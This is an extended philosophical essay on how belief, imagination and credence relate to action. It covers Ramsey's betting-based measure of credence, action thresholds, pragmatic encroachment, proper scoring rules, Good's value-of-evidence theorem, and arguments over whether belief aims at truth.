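Other philosophers deny that imagination directly influences action. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich suggest that a child who pretends has beliefs about what would happen if something were so, and wants to behave in a similar way. Van Leeuwen thinks this account is wrong about some games. He can pretend that a pen is a gun and that he is shooting a professor who gave him a bad grade, but he has never believed that he would shoot anyone over a grade.

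He therefore agrees with Velleman that imagination can motivate people, but denies that it does so in the same way as belief. One of his examples is Josh, whose uncle has left him either a beach house or a smaller house inland with a rat problem. Josh has a lively imagination, and whichever house he gets, he imagines living in the other. But he looks for a surfboard only if he believes he has inherited the beach house, and for an exterminator only if he believes he has inherited the inland one.

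Van Leeuwen explains the difference with a game from his childhood. He and his friend Chris were pretending to fight monsters near a muddy field when Chris called out that he was stuck. Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. Chris said he was *really* stuck, so Van Leeuwen stopped playing and helped him pull his boot out. Then they went back to the game. Van Leeuwen's beliefs determined when he acted on what he imagined. He stabbed at monsters because he believed he was playing, and stopped when he believed his friend needed help. If he had imagined a monster in church, he would not have stabbed at it.

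He also argues that not every state can depend on a setting in this way. To act on imagination only during a game, a person must somehow represent that she is in a game. If that representation also worked only in certain settings, she would need another to represent those settings, and so on without end. Some states must therefore be able to guide action in any setting, and he thinks these are beliefs.

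This is a good answer to the example of the elephant, but a less complete answer to another of Velleman's examples, taken from Hume. A man hanging at a great height in a metal cage may cling to the bars even though he knows the cage is secure, and he does not believe that he is playing a game. Van Leeuwen thinks the clinging is a reflex, which may be right. But he also describes a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who felt compelled to say prayers in sequences of five to protect her family from accidents, though she said she knew the accidents would not happen. Saying prayers in a fixed sequence is not a reflex. Van Leeuwen suggests that her obsessive thoughts had taken on some but not all of the roles of belief, and he limits his thesis to people in good mental health.

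### The part belief plays in reasoning

Glüer and Wikforss also reject Velleman's claim that belief and imagination motivate in the same way. They point out that a child who imagines that a chair is a pail of water normally believes that it is not one, and does not expect to find anything wet in it. Someone who imagines being an eagle and would like to fly is not moved by this to jump off a cliff. Children seem to distinguish imagining from believing as soon as they learn to pretend, at fifteen months, when they show that they know a piece of cloth is only a pretend pillow.

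Beliefs lead to other beliefs, whereas what a child imagines about a chair stays largely separate from what the child concludes about it. Glüer and Wikforss argue that philosophers on both sides have paid too little attention to this difference. They would define belief by its whole role, which includes typically responding to evidence and giving people reasons for further beliefs and actions. They present this as the most promising approach, not as a finished definition.

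People can reason from propositions they do not believe. A mathematician may assume that there is a largest prime number and derive consequences to show that the assumption is false, without coming to believe those consequences. Similarly, a lawyer defending an accused burglar can argue from his innocence, and even work out who else must have had a key, without believing that he is innocent. If she did believe it, she would also conclude that the real burglar was still free, and might check her locks when she got home.

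## Degrees of belief and the decisions they serve

Most people lock their doors at night without believing that a burglar is coming. They think there is a small chance of a burglary, and turning a key takes two seconds. To explain what they do, we need to know how likely they think it is. Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence and give it a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty that the proposition is true and 0 is certainty that it is false.

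### Ramsey's crossroads

Few people could say whether they are 70% or 80% sure of something, so it is not obvious how to put numbers on degrees of belief. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed getting the numbers from action. He thought of the degree of a belief, roughly, as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it" (quoted in Elliott 2019, *Betting against the Zen Monk*). This adds degrees to Bain's definition of belief.

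Ramsey imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he probably knows which road to take. He sets off along it, then sees someone across the fields who could tell him the way. The surer he is of his road, the shorter the detour he will think worth making to ask. Ramsey therefore used the longest detour the traveller would make as a measure of his confidence.

Let *r* be the value to the traveller of taking the right road, *w* the value of taking the wrong one, and *f* the cost of the longest detour he would make. If his credence in his road is *p*, carrying on without asking has an expected value of *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. If he asks, he will certainly take the right road, so asking is worth *r* − *f*. For the longest detour he would make, these two values are equal, which gives:

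> *p* = 1 − *f*/(*r* − *w*)

Suppose the right road is worth 10 to him and the wrong road 2, and he would give up at most 2 to make a detour and ask the way. His credence that he is on the right road is then 1 − 2/8, or 0.75, because carrying on has an expected value of 7.5 + 0.5 = 8, and asking has the same value, 10 − 2 = 8. If he would give up at most 0.4 to ask, his credence would be 0.95.

The method works only if we have the values right. A shy traveller may hate talking to strangers so much that he walks on even though he is far from sure of the road. An observer who considered only the distance across the field would think him more confident than he is. The formula also depends on the stranger knowing the way and telling the truth.

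### A monk without preferences

In 2007 Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek objected to this approach with the example of a Zen monk who has no preferences. He still seems to have credences. He may be almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, and think that a tossed coin is as likely to land heads as tails. But he does not care which road he takes or how far he walks, so *f* and *r* − *w* are both zero, and applying Ramsey's formula would mean dividing zero by zero.

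One could reply that the monk would act on his credences if he came to want something. This is more plausible than the similar reply about the Weather Watchers, because they would need different bodies and he would need only an ordinary desire. But if he gave up his detachment, his opinions might change too, and then his choices would reveal only his new credences. Like the Weather Watchers, the monk can be surprised, so his credences have effects even if he never chooses anything.

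Elliott says that philosophers now often dismiss preference-based accounts of credence out of hand, partly because of cases like the monk. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript to the essay, Ramsey stopped treating probability as a psychological quantity and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. This makes the monk less of a problem for Ramsey, who was no longer claiming to measure something in the monk's mind. But it doesn't explain what the monk's near-certainty about the sunrise is.

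The monk is a good counterexample to the claim that a credence *is* a readiness to choose, but he gives no reason to doubt that the crossroads can show how sure a traveller is, provided the traveller wants to get somewhere.

### The action threshold

Ramsey worked back from a choice to a credence. We can also go the other way and ask how high a credence has to be before a person should act on it. Let *B* be what she gains by acting if the proposition is true, and *C* what she loses by acting if it is false, with doing nothing worth zero. Acting has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is above zero when:

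> *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

This fraction is the action threshold. It is 0.5 when the possible gain and loss are equal, and it gets closer to 1 as the loss grows.

A forager is 0.95 sure that a mushroom is edible. Eating it would improve her supper, a gain of 1, if she is right, and poison her, a loss of 1,000, if she is wrong. Eating it has a positive expected value only if her confidence exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. At 0.95, the expected value is 0.95 − 50 = −49.05, so she leaves the mushroom alone, although it is probably edible. Similarly, it may be worth running from a rustle in the grass that is probably the wind.

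It is harder to say whether she believes that the mushroom is edible. One common proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls the Lockean thesis, is that a person should believe a proposition if and only if her credence in it is above a certain threshold. If that threshold is 0.9, the forager should believe that the mushroom is edible. She can believe this and still refuse to eat it, because poisoning would be very bad.

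Someone who thinks of belief as a readiness to act may want to use the action threshold instead. The forager would then lack the belief, because a credence of 0.95 is too low for her to eat the mushroom. But suppose a friend offers her an even bet of one coin that the mushroom is edible. The threshold for the bet is 0.5, so she should take it. If belief required only a credence above the threshold for the decision in hand, she would both believe and not believe that the mushroom is edible, at the same time and with the same credence.

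### Whether stakes affect knowledge

Some philosophers nevertheless think the stakes can affect whether a person knows something or is justified in believing it. They call this pragmatic encroachment. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) introduces it with two sandwiches, one made with peanut butter and the other with a nut-free spread. A man who made both this morning may seem to know which is which when he is choosing his own lunch, but it is less clear that he knows when he is about to give one to a child with a nut allergy.

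Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath are the best-known defenders of this view. We can set out their reasoning as a conflict between three claims:

1. A person can know something although there is a small chance that it is false.
2. If a person knows something, it is warranted enough for her to act on.
3. Whether a person knows something does not depend on her practical situation, except where that affects how likely she is to be right.

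Suppose the forager's companion has the same evidence about the mushroom but only wants to label a photograph of it. By the first claim, he may know that it is edible. The forager should not act on that proposition, so by the second claim she does not know it. He may therefore know something she does not, even though they have the same evidence and differ only in how bad a mistake would be for them. This contradicts the third claim, which Fantl and McGrath give up.

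Fantl and McGrath extend the argument beyond knowledge in *Pragmatic encroachment* (2012). They say that unless knowledge requires certainty, stakes also affect whether a proposition is warranted enough to be a reason for believing other things. The companion might be entitled to conclude from the mushroom's being edible that the identical ones beside it are edible too, while the forager, who has more at stake, might not.

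Opponents usually object that stakes are irrelevant to truth, since the harm that poisoning would do has no effect on the chance that the mushroom is poisonous. They also find it strange that the forager could come to know the mushroom is edible by losing her appetite. On their view, the evidence determines what she knows, and the stakes affect only what she should do.

These opponents need to explain why it sounds odd to say "I know it's edible, but I won't eat it, because it might be poisonous". They can say that telling people you know a mushroom is edible invites them to eat it, and that the oddness might come from this invitation. But the sentence seems almost as odd when the forager says it silently to herself, so this is at best part of the explanation.

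In *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, McGrath examines a different reply, which grants that whatever a person knows is warranted enough to be a reason for action but denies that raising the stakes can take the knowledge away. In one version, the forager can know that the mushroom is edible and so have a reason to eat it, but the small chance of a terrible outcome defeats that reason. This keeps much of the second claim but makes knowledge less useful as a guide. Before acting on anything she knew, she would also have to use her credence and the stakes to judge whether the risk had defeated that reason.

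The case for encroachment is weaker for belief than for knowledge. The forager's opinion of the mushroom doesn't have to change when she gets hungry. Her credence of 0.95 that it isn't poisonous explains both why she would take the bet and why she won't eat the mushroom, and we can predict either choice without deciding whether to call that credence a belief. In deciding what to eat for supper, she treats the mushroom as poisonous even though she thinks it almost certainly isn't, so her attitude is acceptance rather than belief.

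### When useful credences are accurate ones

A single decision depends only on which side of the threshold for acting a credence is on. If the threshold is 0.9, a person holds back whether her credence is 0.1 or 0.85, so the two are equally useful to her, even though 0.85 is far more accurate if the proposition is true.

People usually form opinions before they know what decisions they will have to make, and then accuracy matters more. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, asks how a person who cares only about practical success would rate a credence in advance. He begins with Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her losses are:

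| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the umbrella | 1 | 2 |
| She leaves it | 4 | 0 |

Alice loses at least 1 when it rains, whatever she does, so leaving the umbrella on a wet day loses her only 3 more than necessary. Taking it on a dry day loses her 2 more than necessary. Her threshold is therefore 2/(3 + 2), or 0.4. Levinstein then divides both avoidable losses by their sum, 5, to set aside how much is at stake, which gives 0.6 for wrongly leaving the umbrella and 0.4 for wrongly taking it.

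We can rescale any choice between acting and holding back so that, if the threshold is *c*, the loss from wrongly acting is *c* and the loss from wrongly holding back is 1 − *c*. Now suppose a person might face any threshold from 0 to 1, with each equally likely and the stakes always the same. She acts whenever her credence *p* is above the threshold.

If the proposition is true, she goes wrong only when the threshold is above *p*, by holding back. To find her average loss, we add up 1 − *c* over all the thresholds from *p* to 1:

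> ∫ₚ¹ (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *p*)²/2

If the proposition is false, she goes wrong only when the threshold is below *p*, by acting:

> ∫₀ᵖ *c* d*c* = *p*²/2

Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain therefore has an average loss of 0.02 if it rains and 0.32 if it doesn't. The first figure is the area of a triangle 0.2 wide and 0.2 high. If it rains, she makes mistakes only at thresholds between 0.8 and 1, and her loss from each mistake falls from 0.2 to 0 across that range.

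| Credence | Average loss if true | Average loss if false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.00125 | 0.45125 |

These losses are half the Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy. The Brier score counts truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and squares the difference between that value and the credence. A credence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the proposition is true and 0.64 if it is false. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) states the same result for predictions of medical risk. So a person who cares only about making good decisions, and expects to meet every threshold equally often, will rank credences the same way as someone who cares only about accuracy as measured by the Brier score.

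The idea of building a score out of many small decisions is older than its use in philosophy. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces it to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) gave a general way of comparing forecasters that includes every simple choice between two acts and every proper scoring rule as special cases. A scoring rule is proper if a person expects no other credence to score better than her own, and strictly proper if she expects every other credence to score worse.

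This property rules out some natural measures of inaccuracy, such as simple distance without squaring. Levinstein imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. A sensible person has a credence of 1/3 in each colour. Whichever ball is drawn, she is off by 2/3 once and by 1/3 twice, for a total of 4/3. Someone with a credence of 0 in each colour is off by 1 once, for a total of only 1. By this measure, he is more accurate than she is whichever ball is drawn. If we square the distances, her total is 2/3 and his is still 1, so she is more accurate.

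Philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake struggle to explain why measures like simple distance are illegitimate, since nothing in the idea of closeness to the truth obviously forbids them. Levinstein can give a practical reason. A person expects her own credences to lead her to the best choices, so if a score is made up of expected losses, she will never expect other credences to score better than her own. He agrees with the accuracy theorists that accuracy, measured by a proper rule, is what makes a credence good, but holds that its value comes from practical success.

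### Which decisions a person expects

The match with the Brier score depends on counting all thresholds equally. Someone who expects many decisions with thresholds near 0 or 1, or high stakes in those decisions, should count those thresholds more heavily. If she weights each threshold *c* by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), she gets the logarithmic score, which for a credence *p* is −ln *p* if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is false. If the proposition is false, moving from a credence of 0.99 to 0.999 raises the Brier score only from about 0.98 to 0.998, but it raises the logarithmic score from about 4.6 to 6.9.

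*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compared rules for combining several forecasts into one, and used one of them, a simple average, to check the link between the logarithmic score and losses from decisions. It calculated how far the averaged forecast fell short of the best possible one, first from the logarithmic score and then by adding up the weighted losses from decisions at every threshold. Both calculations gave 0.0891 bits per round. The paper also notes that the Brier score can rank the same rules in a different order.

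Levinstein's own house illustrates why no standard score fits perfectly. If he were deciding whether to insure it, he would pay much more with a credence of 0.01 that it will burn down next year than with a credence of 0.0001. But he would probably make the same choices with a credence of one in a million as with one in ten million, even though the logarithmic score treats these as importantly different if the house burns down.

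Doctors have made a similar complaint about the Brier score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) discusses an objection by Assel and others that the score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would use. A doctor deciding on a biopsy may think any threshold between 5% and 20% is reasonable, but nobody would wait until cancer was 95% certain. The paper responds by averaging the losses over only the plausible range. This makes the score more relevant to the biopsy decision, but the score no longer distinguishes an estimate of 30% from one of 90%, which would matter to a patient planning the rest of her life, because either estimate would lead to a biopsy at every threshold in the range.

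Some propositions hardly matter to any decision. Levinstein's example is whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, and the walker's belief about the 212 bolts in her handrail matters little more. He allows that an accurate credence has some value, though it may be tiny, as long as she might conceivably face a decision that depends on it. Someone who values true beliefs for their own sake, however, has no reason to care less about the bolts than about facts that affect decisions.

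Levinstein also assumes that a credence does not affect whether the proposition is true and has no value in itself, such as the pleasure a person takes in thinking that her colleagues like her. These assumptions exclude many of the cases that make false beliefs look useful. The nervous walker's belief that her bridge would hold a lorry helped her by steadying her legs, not by improving her choices. So the derivation shows that accuracy is useful for choosing, but an inaccurate belief might still do a person more good in some other way.

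### The value of free evidence

The forager could ask an expert about the mushroom before eating it. Suppose the expert is always right, is standing next to her and charges nothing. If she doesn't ask, she leaves the mushroom and gains nothing. If she asks, there is a 0.95 chance that she will learn it is edible and eat it, for a gain of 1, and a 0.05 chance that she will learn it is poisonous and leave it. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.95.

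I. J. Good argued in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. His reasoning is easy to follow. Whatever the forager learns, she can still do what she would have done without it. She will do something else only if the evidence makes that look better. Averaged over all the answers she might get, choosing after she learns the answer must therefore be at least as good as choosing now. In symbols, where *e* is a possible answer, *a* an act and EU its expected value:

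> Σₑ P(*e*) × maxₐ EU(*a* given *e*) ≥ maxₐ EU(*a*)

The two sides are equal if no answer would change her choice. Suppose a field guide could only raise her credence to 0.99 or lower it to 0.5. Both are below 0.999, so she would leave the mushroom either way, and reading the guide would be worth nothing for this decision.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Ramsey's crossroads example already contains a simple case. The longest detour worth taking to ask the way has a disadvantage of (1 − *p*)(*r* − *w*), which equals the traveller's expected gain from learning the way. If his credence in his road is 0.75 and *r* − *w* is 8, that gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

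The theorem is about expected value, so it allows for bad luck. A usually reliable expert may be wrong this time, and the forager may end up in hospital because she asked. It also has several conditions:

- The evidence must be free, in time and worry as well as money.
- The person must have precise, coherent credences and choose the act with the highest expected value.
- She must respond to evidence by conditionalizing, which means that her new credence in a proposition is her old credence in it given what she has learned.
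- Getting the evidence must not itself change what she can do or what will happen.

The last condition is easy to break. A birdwatcher who walks closer to see whether a bird is a kingfisher may frighten it away. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false and looks for the presuppositions behind the proof. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the view that supposed exceptions always involve a hidden cost of learning. On that view, losing the bird is a cost of looking, so the theorem still holds. But the birdwatcher then has to know what her looking might change before she can tell whether the evidence is free.

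In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow think Good's theorem may be false and the advice to look before you leap needs correcting. They recommend making what you do depend on the answer to a question, and looking only when looking is a way to do this. They worry partly about inexact observation. Good treats learning as finding out which of several distinct answers is correct, but a person who glances at a distant clock may not be able to tell exactly what she has learned.

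Good assumed that people learn propositions for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the same result for people who update on uncertain evidence by Richard Jeffrey's rule, as when someone sees a mushroom's colour in poor light. But *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise credences, such as a forager who can say only that the chance is between 0.6 and 0.95.

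When someone can gather only limited evidence, what they should find out can depend on what they will use it for. Levinstein describes Alice wondering whether her favourite team will win, with a credence of 0.5. She can look up who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or try something that has a 20% chance of telling her the result for certain and otherwise tells her nothing. By the Brier score, her expected inaccuracy is 0.1875 after the first and 0.2 after the second, so she should look up the pitcher. By the logarithmic score, it is about 0.56 after the first and 0.55 after the second, so she should take the 20% chance of certainty. Some evidence is better whatever she wants it for. If two polling companies use equally sound methods, but one has asked 5,000 voters and the other 50, she should prefer the larger poll for any decision that depends on who will win.

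## Truth as the aim of belief

A walker who miscounts the bolts in a handrail has a mistaken belief, even if the mistake never leads her to make a worse decision. Many philosophers conclude that truth is the standard for judging beliefs, whether or not a decision depends on them, and they express this view by saying that "belief aims at truth."

The phrase "belief aims at truth" needs interpreting because, as Engel points out in *Truth and the Aim of Belief* (2005), beliefs cannot literally aim at anything. But there are three well-known arguments that truth is part of what belief is, and we can state them without deciding what "aim" means.

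### Believing at will

Nobody seems able to believe that it is Tuesday just by deciding to. Aristotle said that *doxa* is not up to us, and Williams tried to explain why in *Problems of the Self*.

He compares belief with blushing. A woman can make herself blush by thinking of an embarrassing scene, but perhaps nobody can blush directly, in the way that people can hold their breath. If so, that is only a fact about human beings, and it might have been otherwise. Williams thinks the inability to believe at will goes deeper. His argument runs roughly like this:

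1. If a person can acquire beliefs at will, she can know that she has this ability.
2. To know this, she must be able to recognise some belief of hers as one she acquired at will.
3. If she acquired a belief at will, she acquired it without regard to whether it was true.
4. She cannot take something to be true while knowing that she holds it without regard to whether it is true.
5. Therefore, she cannot acquire beliefs at will.

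The fourth premise matters most to the argument. Suppose a man decides to believe that his lottery ticket will win, and succeeds. When he asks himself why he believes it, he has to answer that he decided to, and it is hard to see how he could go on expecting the money. If a friend then told him that the draw was rigged in his favour, he could remember his decision and still believe he would win, because he would now have another basis for his belief.

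According to Buckareff, many philosophers regard Williams's argument as a failure. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard University course handout, lists several doubts about it. One is that a person can sometimes know that she has a capacity without being able to recognise a case of it. For example, people know that they can forget things, but nobody can identify a particular fact that she has forgotten and still does not remember. Williams could reply that people don't forget things on purpose.

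Another doubt about the argument is that someone might be able to believe at will only when her evidence is evenly balanced. She would not be disregarding the truth altogether, because she would have no choice when the evidence strongly favored one side. The argument therefore works better against someone who claims she can believe whatever she likes than against someone who claims only this limited ability.

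Williams also argues that, when a belief comes from perception, we have to be able to say that a man came to hold it *because it was so*, and because his eyes and ears were working. If he could produce the state at will, it would have no regular connection with his surroundings. This is a good reason to think that people cannot choose most of their beliefs, but it doesn't rule out an occasional exception, just as a thermometer is still a thermometer if someone once forced it to read 20 degrees.

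### Asking whether to believe something

Whiting (2013), in *Reasons for Belief, Reasons for Action, the Aim of Belief*, imagines Barton, whose play has just opened on Broadway. Believing that the critics loved it would make Barton happy. He can treat this as a reason to read the favourable reviews, but not as a reason to think that the critics loved the play. If he asks himself whether to believe that they loved it, he will find himself asking whether they did.

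Philosophers call this feature of belief transparency. Nishi Shah and David Velleman use it to argue that truth is part of the concept of belief. Their argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, has four steps:

1. When a person deliberates about whether to believe something, she settles the question by settling whether it is true.
2. In such deliberation, then, only evidence can move her.
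3. When she is not deliberating, other things can affect what she believes, as in wishful thinking.
4. The best explanation is that the concept of belief includes a norm of truth. Someone who asks what to believe is using the concept, so she applies the norm. Someone who drifts into a comforting belief is not using it.

The argument explains why Barton could slide into thinking that his play was a success but could not reason his way to that belief from the pleasure it would give him. Its last step is weak. Critics such as Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen and Conor McHugh object that recognising a norm does not usually move people so reliably. A driver can know the speed limit and exceed it, so we still need to know why Barton cannot knowingly break the norm of truth. Steglich-Petersen's own explanation is that someone who asks whether to believe a proposition is trying to get the answer right,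 so she considers only what bears on the answer.

There may also be exceptions to transparency. Fileva (2018), in *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?*, describes trying to come to believe that there is something good in every human being by calling to mind murderers who were once good and sensitive children. She counts this as directing attention rather than gathering evidence. Even so, the method works only by making the claim *seem* true. The stories are needed because reflecting on how pleasant the belief would be is not enough to produce it.

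### Correct beliefs

The third argument starts from the idea that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Ralph Wedgwood's version is short:

1. Necessarily, true beliefs are correct and false beliefs are incorrect.
2. Whatever is necessarily so of beliefs is part of their nature.
3. Therefore, this standard is part of the nature of belief.

The second premise is too strong. Kit Fine pointed out that Socrates is necessarily the only member of the set that contains only Socrates, but belonging to that set is not part of what it is to be Socrates. Defenders of the argument need another reason to tie correctness to the nature of belief. They usually say that the standard of correctness is what separates belief from attitudes such as imagining, in which falsehood is not a mistake. This reason will not persuade anyone who thinks, like Glüer and Wikforss, that belief's role in reasoning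 already separates it from imagination.

Even if truth is the standard for belief, it does not follow that anyone is trying to meet it. Owens (2003) points out in *Does belief have an aim?* that a false assertion is incorrect, just as a false belief is, yet a liar makes an assertion and intends it to be false. So to claim that belief *aims* at truth is to claim more than that truth is its standard.

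### Truth as a goal

On the most literal reading, the aim of belief is a goal. Velleman says that to believe a proposition is to regard it as true with the aim of doing so only if it is true. The goal sometimes belongs to the believer, who considers a question and wants to accept whichever answer is right, and sometimes to a part of her mind that regulates beliefs automatically. Steglich-Petersen limits the goal to cases where a person is deliberately making up her mind. He compares believing with concealing, because a person conceals a letter only if she has the goal of keeping someone from finding it. He counts other states as beliefs if they are to some degree suited to the goal such a believer would have.

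This reading makes it easy to explain why people should follow their evidence. A stamp collector who wants only Penny Blacks has an obvious reason to check a stamp's documents before he buys it. If believing is a way of pursuing truth, believers have the same kind of reason to look at the evidence, so we do not need to suppose that rules about evidence have a mysterious authority of their own.

Owens objects that people do not pursue truth in believing the way they pursue other goals. He compares belief with guessing, which he thinks really does aim at truth. A man offered $1 million to guess that he is seven feet tall cannot do so, because he knows roughly how tall he is and would not be trying to get the answer right. But a guesser also weighs truth against his other goals. If a quiz master offers $1 million for stating the world's population to within ten million, a contestant with no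 idea of the answer should still guess, since he loses nothing by being wrong.

However large the prize, it would not be reasonable for a contestant to *believe* his answer, and a rational contestant remains undecided. Owens thinks it is absurd to explain this by saying that believers care more than guessers about avoiding error. Even a 0.1% chance of winning would be worth $1,000 on average, and no sane person cares that much about avoiding a false belief about the world's population.

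The contestant also controls when he guesses, because he can decide that he has thought for long enough and had better say something. A stamp collector can decide to buy a stamp in the same way, but a person cannot make herself believe something by reflecting that she has spent enough time on it.

Shah and Velleman reply that we should not expect people to control guesses and beliefs in the same way, because a guess is an act and a belief is a state. This helps explain the timing, but not why the prize carries no weight. Judging that something is so is a mental act too, and Whiting notes that people do not treat practical benefits as reasons for judging either. Steglich-Petersen replies that the aim of belief interacts with other aims. Owens accepts something close to this, because he thinks how much evidence a person needs before making up her mind depends partly on how important the question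 is. But a bribe favours one answer, while the importance of a question does not, so the bribe is the hard case for those who think truth is a goal like any other.

Whiting tries to explain why the bribe has no weight. Hayley is deciding whether to go to the cinema. A new Wim Wenders film gives her a reason to go only if it is actually showing. Whiting argues that people aim to act on genuine reasons, and that they act on what they believe. They therefore aim to believe only what could be a genuine reason, and so only what is true. Hayley might enjoy believing that the film is showing, but her enjoyment would not make the belief true. On this account, her interest in truth does not compete with her practical goals, because it comes from her being someone who acts for reasons.

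If Whiting is right, belief aims at truth *because* it guides action. His account is least convincing for beliefs that will never guide action. As an example, he imagines a monetary reward for believing that David Cameron's doctor's uncle has 132,487 hairs on his head. He replies that no belief is completely isolated, since this one involves others about families and numbers, and that people aim at truth in their beliefs generally and cannot give up that aim for just one. This may explain why nobody can treat the money as a reason for the belief about the hairs, but it does not explain why someone who could give up the aim for that belief would be unreasonable to do so.

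### Truth as a norm

Shah's main objection to treating the aim of belief as a goal is that the goal must be either too weak or too strong. If it is weak enough to leave room for wishful thinking, it cannot explain why only evidence counts when a person deliberates. If it is strong enough to exclude everything but evidence, it implies that wishful thinking does not occur. He prefers to treat the aim as a norm. People can break a norm and still be subject to it, as chess players can with the rules of chess, so wishful thinkers can have real beliefs that are incorrect.

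Engel says that one ought to believe a proposition *only if* it is true, and Whiting says that one *may* believe a proposition if and only if it is true. These versions avoid the stronger norm that one ought to believe a proposition if and only if it is true, which would require people to believe every truth, including the number of blades of grass on every lawn. Both versions allow a person to have no opinion about the grass.

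Glüer and Wikforss object that such a norm cannot guide anyone. Someone told to take an umbrella only if it is raining can look out of the window, conclude that it is raining, and then follow the instruction. Someone told to believe that it is raining only if it is raining must also find out whether it is. But once she has concluded that it is raining, she already believes it, so the norm can no longer guide her in forming that belief.

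Papineau (2013), an opponent of the norm, replies to this in *There Are No Norms of Belief*. He agrees that the norm gives no direct guidance, but says that a person who wants to comply with it can adopt other rules as a means. She can resolve to believe a proposition only if her informants are experts, or only if she has considered the alternatives. She can check whether these conditions hold before she has decided whether the proposition is true. This seems right, and it resembles how people follow other instructions that they cannot apply directly. An investor cannot apply "buy low and sell high" at the moment of buying, but can still learn which habits help.

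Papineau himself objects that we do not need a special norm for belief. Doctors ought to have true beliefs about how to cure diseases, but that is a moral duty, like the duty to drive carefully. Papineau wants true beliefs about Tottenham Hotspur's fixtures because he wants to see them play. If nothing of moral, personal or aesthetic value depends on a belief, he sees nothing wrong with its being false. He imagines John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels well, so he is confident that he does not have it and never takes the simple test. His false belief spares him distress and makes no practical difference to anyone.

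We would still call John's belief unjustified. Papineau compares this with calling a chess move "best". Moving the queen may be your best move, but it does not follow that you ought to make it if you do not care about winning and winning would badly distress your opponent. He also asks how a special norm of belief would combine with other considerations. If John's error counts against his belief, there seems to be no scale for judging how serious it must be to outweigh his peace of mind.

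Papineau's opponents can say that a state is a belief only if a norm of truth governs it. In reply, he imagines "schmelievers", whose states come from perception, guide action and have the function of tracking the truth, but whose society has no general rule that these states should be true. If a schmeliever is wrong about the blades of grass, Papineau thinks she has done nothing wrong. Even if she has no beliefs, because we reserve the word for people who recognise the rule, this fact about usage does not show that anyone *ought* to follow the rule.

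Jonathan Adler and Michael Hicks defend a special ethics of belief by pointing out that other people can always ask us why we believe something, and that "no reason" is not an acceptable answer. Fileva replies that there are also norms against asking. If a gravely ill woman has convinced herself that she will recover, her friends should not demand evidence. This is a fair point about manners, but her friends could keep quiet and still think her belief lacks support. Papineau's argument is better, because he can accept that her belief is unjustified and deny only that she ought to give it up.

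### Truth and biological function

Papineau thinks belief aims at truth in one sense, which concerns its biological function. Each desire has the function of bringing about a particular result, such as getting food. Beliefs have no such result of their own, and their function is instead to help select actions that will satisfy whichever desires are active. To do this, they have to carry information about the world.

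This reading can explain why evidence constrains what we believe, and it does not need to assume that anyone has a goal or a duty. A belief that responded to a person's hopes would be a poor guide to what her actions would achieve. Papineau suggests that this is why people match their beliefs to their evidence and cannot simply believe what they like. The reading also easily allows for wishful thinking, because mechanisms often fail to do what they are for.

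On his account, the function of belief does not determine what we should believe. Suppose a woman can win a valuable bet by not blinking when something moves towards her eye, and she knows it will not touch her. She will blink anyway, because she evolved to, but she would be better off not blinking. Similarly, people may be unable to ignore evidence even when they would benefit from ignoring it. This reading depends on whether natural selection really favours true beliefs, which is a separate question.

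### The climber and the reward

Fileva accepts that evidence limits what people can reasonably believe, but denies that this gives belief an aim. A person out for a walk must obey the law, but she goes out to enjoy the weather, not to do something legal. Likewise, the gravely ill woman may come to believe that she will recover because she wants to recover and thinks that optimism will help. Given the evidence, she could not reasonably believe that she had *already* recovered. Within that limit, Fileva says, the belief is permissible, and its aim is recovery.

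One might suspect that the patient does not really believe she will recover. She would be astonished to find no popcorn on the table where she thought she had left it, but hardly astonished to learn that she was dying. Fileva answers that some patients only tell themselves they will recover, while others convince themselves, and the real conviction is what lifts their mood. A patient with a one-in-ten chance could reasonably believe that she may well recover, but Fileva has not shown that she could reasonably be convinced that she will.

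William James's example of a climber who must leap across a gap to save his life avoids some of this difficulty. The climber can make the leap only if he believes that he can. Suppose that a confident climber would clear the gap nine times out of ten and a doubtful one never would. Then he is probably right if he believes he will make it, and right if he is certain he will fall. He cannot decide what to believe by looking at the evidence first, because the odds depend on what he believes.

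Someone who cared only about accuracy would prefer the climber to despair. If he has a credence of 0.9 and a 0.9 chance of success, his expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. If he has a credence of 0 and no chance of success, his score is 0, which is perfect. If he ought to be confident, as nearly everyone would say, it is because he wants to live.

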